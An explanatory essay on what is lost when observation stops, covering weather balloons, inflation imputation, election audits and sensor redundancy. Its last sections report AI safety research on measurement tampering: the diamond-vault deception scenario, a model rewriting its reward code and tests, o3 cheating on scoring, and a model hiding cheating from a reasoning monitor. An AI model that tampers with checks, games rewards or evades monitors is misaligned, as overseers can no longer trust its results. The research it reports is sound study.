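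The agency has asked for "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Even one visit to a bombed site would give it a baseline for later inspections, though it would not fully explain the missing months. If inspectors found 400 of the 440 kilograms, they would still have to work out whether the bombs had scattered the rest or somebody had taken it, which gets harder as evidence at the site decays.

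### Weather balloons in the United States

A weather balloon carries a small package of instruments up to about 30 kilometres, and the instruments radio back temperature, humidity, pressure and wind as they rise. Weather services around the world release their balloons at about midnight and noon Universal Time each day, so that the readings together describe the whole atmosphere at one moment. The noon launch takes place in the early morning in the United States.

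The US National Weather Service began cutting weather balloon launches in early 2025 because it was short of staff (Pillion, 2025, *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*). It lost about 15% of its employees to federal cuts that year and was hiring hundreds of entry-level replacements by July 2026, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*. For months, much of the country from the Great Plains westwards had no morning readings. Many stations launched a balloon later in the day, so they still measured the air above them, but not at the same time as other stations.

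The morning launches returned on 1 November 2026. The meteorologist Alan Gerard noticed that the map of readings was suddenly full and learned from former colleagues that headquarters had ordered the change some weeks earlier (Gerard, 2026, *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*). CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* confirms that the order went to offices nationwide. As far as Gerard knows, Alaska still has serious gaps. These also affect forecasts for the rest of North America, because winter weather often arrives from Alaska.

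It is hard to say how much the missing balloons worsened forecasts. The Weather Service has maintained that its services did not get worse. Gerard, who has followed the problem closely, calls the evidence on computer models mixed, but is certain that many forecasters became less confident in their data. The president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compared the launches to bolts in a steel building, because nobody can say how many a builder can leave out before the building becomes unsafe. Some launches may be redundant, though, since satellites and airliners also measure the atmosphere and covered some of what the balloons missed.

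Forecasters can estimate a weather balloon's value by rerunning an old forecast without the balloon's readings and comparing both versions with the weather that followed. They can do this only for days when somebody launched a balloon. A weather service that cuts launches therefore loses readings it can't collect later, along with some of the evidence that would show how the cut affected its forecasts.

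### Why AI forecasts need fresh observations

Since about 2023, AI models have matched or beaten traditional forecasting models on many measures, and they need far less computing power to run. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, learned from about four decades of weather data. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours from now, and then uses that prediction to go six hours further. Each forecast still depends on someone supplying the current state of the atmosphere.

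That usually comes from data assimilation, which combines observations with a model's previous forecast. For a single temperature, the calculation is

best estimate = forecast + *k* × (observation − forecast)

*k* = *f*² / (*f*² + *o*²)

where *f* is the typical error of the forecast and *o* is the typical error of the observation. Suppose the last forecast gives 10°C for the air above Denver, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a balloon measures 13°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. Then *k* is 4/5, the best estimate is 12.4°C, and its typical error is 0.9 degrees. Without the balloon, the estimate stays at 10°C and its error stays at 2 degrees.

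Errors in a weather forecast's starting state grow as the forecast runs. If they double every two days, an error of half a degree reaches 4 degrees after six days, while an error of 1 degree gets there after four. A better model may slow this growth, but it cannot account for a pocket of warm air that no instrument measured and earlier data did not suggest. If each day's forecast starts from the previous one without new measurements, nothing corrects the errors, and after a few weeks the model will produce plausible weather unrelated to the actual weather.

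Some newer systems, such as Aardvark Weather, skip the traditional assimilation step and predict directly from observations, but they still need the instruments. Bormann, Healy and colleagues (2026), in *Building tomorrow's weather and climate observing systems*, published by the European weather centre ECMWF, point out that large gaps in observations remain over oceans and thinly populated land, and that tomorrow's weather often comes from these regions. A UN fund pays for equipment and support in countries that cannot afford to keep their own stations running.

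Observations also reveal faults in the models. CIRES (2026), a research institute in Colorado, describes how researchers compared field measurements in Oklahoma with the output of a traditional weather model. After sunrise, warm air starts to rise and mix with the air above. The model started this mixing about an hour late, partly because its simulated soil warmed too slowly on calm mornings. An AI model trained partly on the output of such a model could learn the same delay, and comparing the two models would not reveal the error.

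### Prices that nobody collected

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures inflation with about 100,000 prices a month, and its staff collect most of them by visiting or phoning shops and other businesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). Some prices are always missing, and the Bureau estimates them from other prices, a method called imputation.

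If a collector can't get the price of milk in a Denver shop, the Bureau of Labor Statistics tries up to three methods to fill the gap, each further removed from the milk in that shop. It first uses how collected prices for the same item moved in the same area, which its *Imputation* (2025) calls "home cell" imputation. If there are no such prices, it uses the same item in other areas or related items in the same area, which Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025) defines as "different cell" imputation. If that also fails, it carries the last known price forward.

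Different-cell imputation accounted for 9% of imputed prices in February 2025 and 36% in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). It ranged from 37% to 40% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent*. These are shares of the missing prices, not of all prices, so if 15% of all prices were missing, a 40% share would be 6% of the total.

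The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut back its price collection in 2025, partly because it was short of collectors during a federal hiring freeze. It stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, in April and in Buffalo, New York, in June, and cut the sample in its other 72 areas by about 15% on average. When it recalculated past inflation without the three cities, the national 12-month rate changed by less than 0.01 percentage points on average (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025, *More information on CPI collection reductions*).

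That average understates the size of the changes because increases and decreases cancel out. Rounded to the usual one decimal place, the recalculated rate was 0.1 points too high in 14 of 77 months and 0.1 too low in 11, so it was wrong about one month in three. Rounding probably enlarged some tiny differences to 0.1 points, which is still a small error. But the test did not cover the 15% cut elsewhere, and the Bureau did not measure the effect on figures for individual cities or products. People in Buffalo could no longer use this survey to find out how fast local prices were rising.

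In October 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect any survey prices because the federal government had shut down. Its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the usual forms of imputation need some current prices to copy from, so the Bureau had to carry every survey price forward. For most goods it used September's prices. For rents it had to go back to April, because it surveys each group of homes only every six months.

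The Bureau turns a group's six-month change in rent into a monthly one by taking the sixth root. If rents rise 1.5% in six months, the index rises by about 0.25% in the month of the survey. In October the "new" rents were copies of the April ones, so the index did not move. When collectors returned to the same homes in April 2026, the Bureau compared the rents they collected with figures that were a year old. Taking the sixth root of a 3% increase over 12 months gives about 0.49% for one month, and the published rent index rose 0.49% that April, after 0.16% in March.

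In a later article, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared the published figures with those that several other ways of filling the gap would have produced. From October to March, the published 12-month increase in rents was 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points lower than under the alternatives. In November it was 2.96% instead of 3.21% to 3.50%. The versions converged in April, when real rents had replaced the estimates. The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026) explains that the Bureau also could not calculate a 12-month inflation rate for October 2026, because it had no index for October 2025.

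The Bureau knew that October rents were unlikely to have stayed the same, but it assumed no change because that was the documented rule, and a new method chosen at the last minute could have looked like manipulation. This was a defensible choice. The Bureau published a dash for the missing month, explained what it had done and correctly predicted when the error would disappear. A statistical agency can't always avoid estimates, but it can label them so that users can distinguish them from collected data.

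| Case | What people stopped observing | What filled the gap | What a later visit can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's bombed nuclear sites | Uranium stocks, since June 2025 | An estimate from before the bombing, and satellite images | The current stock, but not a full account of what moved |
| US weather balloons | The air above many stations each morning, for months | Satellites, aircraft, later launches and model forecasts | Nothing from the missed mornings |
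| US rents | Rents in October 2025 | Rents from April 2025 | The level of rents by April 2026, but not October's change |

Keeping observers costs money every year, while the harm from losing them often appears only later, so their jobs are easy to cut. Replacing them takes longer than cutting their jobs because new staff need training. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* reports that several US statistical agencies have started hiring again but still have substantially fewer staff than before 2025.

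### Checking a machine count against paper

Nobody can visit every shop or weigh every container every day. Elections offer a well-tested way to control a large automated system with a small number of physical checks. In most of the United States, machines count votes recorded on paper. In a risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, people check the machines' result by reading a random sample of the paper records. Colorado ran the first regular statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

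The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will accept a wrong winner. If the limit is 5% and the machines named the wrong candidate, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects the result. Officials keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot.

In a ballot-polling audit, officials draw ballots at random, note the vote on each, and keep a running product that starts at 1. If the machines reported a share *s* for the winner, officials multiply the product by 2*s* for each vote for the winner and by 2(1 − *s*) for each vote for the loser. They stop when the product reaches 1 divided by the risk limit. For a reported result of 55 to 45 and a risk limit of 5%, they multiply by 1.1 for each vote for the winner and by 0.9 for each vote for the loser, and they stop when the product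 reaches 20.

A sample of 600 ballots with the expected 330 votes for the winner and 270 for the loser gives

1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2

which is just enough. The factors are likelihood ratios, since a vote for the winner is 1.1 times as probable in a 55 to 45 result as in a tie. If the real result was a tie or a loss, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. When the machines are right, the average number of ballots needed is roughly

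*n* ≈ 2 ln(1/*α*) / *m*²

where *α* is the risk limit and *m* is the margin as a share of the ballots, here 0.10. This gives 599. Some audits will finish sooner and others will need many more.

A ballot-comparison audit checks each sampled ballot against the machine's own record of that ballot. The worst error on a single ballot is a vote for the loser that the machine recorded for the winner, which changes the margin by two votes. To create a false lead of 10% of the ballots, the machines must therefore have misread at least 5% of them. If they had, the chance of drawing *n* ballots without finding an error would be at most

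(1 − *m*/2)ⁿ

which is 0.95ⁿ in this example. That falls below 5% at 59 ballots. The usual method sets a slightly stricter standard so that it can allow for a few harmless errors, and needs 61. The reasoning is the same as in the zero-error rule for sampling claims in AI summaries.

| Reported result | Ballots drawn at random | Ballots compared with their own records |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | about 150 | about 30 |
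| 55 to 45 | about 600 | about 60 |
| 51 to 49 | about 15,000 | about 300 |
| 50.1 to 49.9 | about 1.5 million | about 3,000 |

A matching ballot in a comparison audit is weaker evidence than a vote for the winner in a polling audit. It multiplies the odds by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, while the vote for the winner multiplies them by 1.1. But if the machines are accurate, every comparison adds evidence in the same direction. In the polling audit, the 270 votes for the loser cancel most of the evidence from the 330 votes for the winner. This is why halving the margin doubles the work in a comparison audit but quadruples it in a polling audit.

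The size of the electorate hardly matters in either method. About 60 comparisons are enough for a 55 to 45 result whether there are 50,000 ballots or 5 million. When the margin is very small, a polling audit may need more ballots than exist. Georgia audited its 2020 presidential race, which had a margin of about 0.3%, by counting all 5 million ballots by hand. The count confirmed the winner and turned up about 2,600 ballots in Floyd County that officials had never scanned.

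Comparison audits need equipment that many places don't have. The machine must keep a record for each ballot, and officials must be able to find the matching piece of paper. Some scanners don't record the order of ballots, because someone who watched voters queue could use that order to work out how they voted. Large central scanners can print a number on each ballot after it has been separated from the voter's name. Officials also have to finalize the machine records before anyone knows which ballots the audit will draw. Otherwise a dishonest official could correct the records for those ballots and leave the rest false. Colorado rolls ten-sided dice in public to start the random selection.

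### What the audit assumes about the paper

The audit treats the paper ballots as ground truth, so whoever controls them can control the outcome. If somebody adds, removes or replaces enough ballots after a correct machine count, the audit may lead to a hand count that puts the wrong candidate in office. If somebody alters the ballots before the machines read them, the ballots will match the machine records and the audit will pass.

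Officials therefore need evidence about the paper from other sources. They can compare the number of ballots in each box with the number of voters who signed in, and keep a log of every box and its contents. They can also close the boxes with numbered seals and have two people from opposing parties present whenever anyone opens a box. A seal does not stop a thief, and a skilled thief may replace it without leaving a mark, but the thief would also have to get past the log and the second person. If these records have serious gaps, the 5% limit no longer applies, because the calculation starts from the ballots in the boxes.

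A paper ballot must also show what the voter wanted. Some American voters make their choices on a touchscreen, and a machine prints the ballot. Bernhard and colleagues (2020) ran a mock election in Michigan in which the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. Without any reminder to check, only 40% of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6% reported the error to a poll worker. Hand-marked ballots do not depend on voters checking a printout.

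The same approach can work for other automated systems if each machine record corresponds to something a person can go and examine. Suppose software rates 20,000 bridges as sound from drone pictures. To show at a 5% risk limit that fewer than 1% of those ratings are wrong, engineers would have to visit 299 bridges and find no error. The engineers need to choose the bridges at random after the ratings are final, because the calculation is invalid if the software's supplier suggests which ones to visit. They should also record their own verdicts before seeing the software's.

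### Why two sensors can fail together

An engineer who can't often visit a bridge may install a sensor on it, and a second in case the first goes wrong. If each gives a false reading 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be wrong at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Sensors that share a power supply, a software update or a manufacturer can also fail for the same reason. If a share *β* of each sensor's failures comes from causes that affect both, the chance that both are wrong is about

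*βp* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)²

where *p* is the failure rate of one sensor. With *p* at 1% and *β* at one tenth, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. The pair is eleven times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests, although nine failures in ten have nothing to do with each other.

A third sensor of the same type barely helps, because the shared causes affect it too and the total stays at about 0.1%. Replacing one of the two with an instrument that works differently helps more. At Three Mile Island, the hot drain pipe was better evidence about the valve than a second identical lamp would have been.

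Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became unreliable. Its three airspeed probes were all the same model, and ice crystals in the cloud it was flying through probably blocked them together. The readings soon recovered, but by then the autopilot had switched off, and the crew lost control. All 228 people on board died. The probe faults were only one of the causes, but counting the probes would have overstated the protection they gave.

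It takes a lot of testing to find out how independent two sensors are. If their joint failure rate is 0.11%, an engineer would expect about one joint failure in 1,000 checks, and would need some 2,800 checks with no joint failure to rule out that rate at 95% confidence. Few buyers will do this, so they usually have to ask what the sensors have in common instead. People who use one AI model to check another face the same question. If both models learned from similar data, they may make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

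### Systems that act on their own measurements

So far the failures have been accidents. But if engineers reward an automated system for good readings and it can access the sensors, the system can cause all of them to give false readings. Adding more sensors that it can access may then help very little.

The best-known account of this problem is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that researches AI safety. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating the doors, robot arms and other machinery, while its owners watch through a camera. They train it by choosing plans that lead to footage of the diamond still in place. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI could also arrive at such a plan by itself, because its training rewards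 footage that shows the diamond, whether or not the diamond is there.

To predict what the camera will show, the AI has to keep track of the thief and the picture in some form, so its internal numbers may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The report examines whether the AI's owners could train an additional part, called a reporter, to use that information to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

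"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond, and a "reporter" trained to answer questions about whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases: one that translates what the AI's internal numbers contain about the diamond, and one that predicts what a person would conclude from the camera footage.

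| What happened | What the footage shows | Reporter that translates the AI's information | Reporter that predicts a person's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the lens | A diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only when the footage deceives people, and the owners can't correctly label an example that deceives them. If they label the last case "yes" by mistake, the training will favour the wrong reporter. More cameras would reveal the picture on the lens, so people could label this case, but a more capable system could find a plan that deceives people despite the extra cameras. Christiano and colleagues looked for a method that would work even then. They examined many proposals, including ones that penalise a reporter for being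 too complicated, and found a possible counterexample to each.

The strength of this argument depends on how capable the system is. The report deliberately assumes the worst case. Ordinary training might still produce the honest reporter, perhaps because translating is simpler than imitating a person. Tests limited to cases that people understand can't confirm this, so the researchers wanted a reason to expect it in advance.

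Christiano's short story from the same year, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, describes how the problem might develop. Automated systems run much of the economy, and people judge them by sensors and reports. Occasionally someone discovers that a system has produced good readings without good results. People then add sensors and retrain the systems, which fixes the known failures. But the systems that score well after each round include some that also deceive the new sensors. Eventually the machines control the cameras so completely that the footage looks fine whatever is happening to the people. The story is fiction and doesn't prove that events would go this way, but it shows how fixing each known failure can make the remaining ones harder to see.

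### Experiments on measurement tampering

In 2023, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the diamond problem into one that others could test. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* contains four sets of text examples. Each example describes a situation and includes several measurements meant to show whether a certain outcome occurred. In one set, the text is a short computer program and the measurements are test results. In some examples every measurement is positive because the outcome occurred, and in others because something tampered with all of them.

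The task was to tell these two groups apart, using a language model that had learned to predict the measurements but never saw labels showing which positive results were false. Some methods did better than simple comparisons on most of the sets, partly by using examples the researchers knew were free of tampering, but none was as accurate as a model could be with the true labels. The results were encouraging because they showed that a model's internal information can sometimes reveal a false measurement. But the researchers had written the tampering into the examples, so the test did not show how a system would tamper if training had taught it to.

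In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward dishonestly, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those 45 it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. The rate was low and the training was artificial, but the researchers had not taught the model to tamper with its reward code.

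By 2025, a commercial model was doing similar things without such preparation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. In one attempt, the model copied the answer the scoring software had already worked out and disabled a step the timer needed to measure the program's speed correctly. METR found attempts to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of runs on another. The model could see the scoring code in the first set, which probably made cheating easier.

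Researchers can often catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tests. The model kept cheating but wrote about it less, so the monitor missed much of it. A detector is most useful for finding out what a system does, because once engineers train the system to satisfy the detector, a good score may mean only that the system has learned to avoid detection.

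All these experiments involve digital measurements, such as test results and timers, which a program can change more easily than the reading on a thermometer or a set of scales. A system that controls machinery can also affect physical sensors, though with more effort.

### What an independent sensor adds

The owners of the diamond could send a guard who opens the vault, tests the stone and reports on paper. This helps because the guard's observations and report don't pass through the AI. Suppose the guard has a one in ten chance of visiting on any given day. If the diamond disappears, the chance that the guard hasn't discovered the loss after 30 days is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But if the AI can read the guard's calendar, it can put the diamond back before each visit, as Chinese officials prepared fields for visitors in 1958. The guard should therefore roll dice each morning to decide whether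 to visit, and keep the visit out of any system that the AI can read.

If the owners use every one of the guard's reports to retrain the AI, they will reward plans that satisfy the guard, whether or not the diamond is safe. They can keep the results of some visits out of training and use them only as a check. Even then, they can spoil the check by replacing one system after another until one passes.

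Suppose owners try 100 systems, of which 90 are honest, nine tamper in ways the guard notices and one tampers in a way the guard misses. Of the 91 that pass, one is dishonest, or about 1%. Now suppose the job is so difficult that only one system does it honestly, and the guard catches 98 of the others but misses one. Two systems pass, and one of them is dishonest. The guard is no less careful in the second case, but a pass is much weaker evidence of honesty. Owners should keep a record of how many systems failed before one passed, and treat a long list of failures as a reason to doubt the last result.

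A sensor also checks only what it measures. A scale can't detect that someone has swapped the diamond for glass of the same weight, so the guard needs a test that glass would fail. The guard can't check a second vault that nobody has mentioned, just as the IAEA can't inspect a plant whose location it doesn't know. A visit also doesn't help if the system can persuade the guard that everything is in order or keep the guard out, as a government can refuse inspectors.

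Many things that people want from AI systems cannot be checked by anything like opening the vault. An engineer can check whether a bridge has a crack, but no instrument can directly measure whether a model's advice on a merger was honest, or whether a plan will still look wise in 20 years. People can still test the physical claims on which the advice depends, such as the amount of stock in a warehouse, and wait to see how some of the predictions turn out. No independent sensor can show whether the rest of the advice reflects the model's own information, which is the question Christiano and colleagues were trying to answer.
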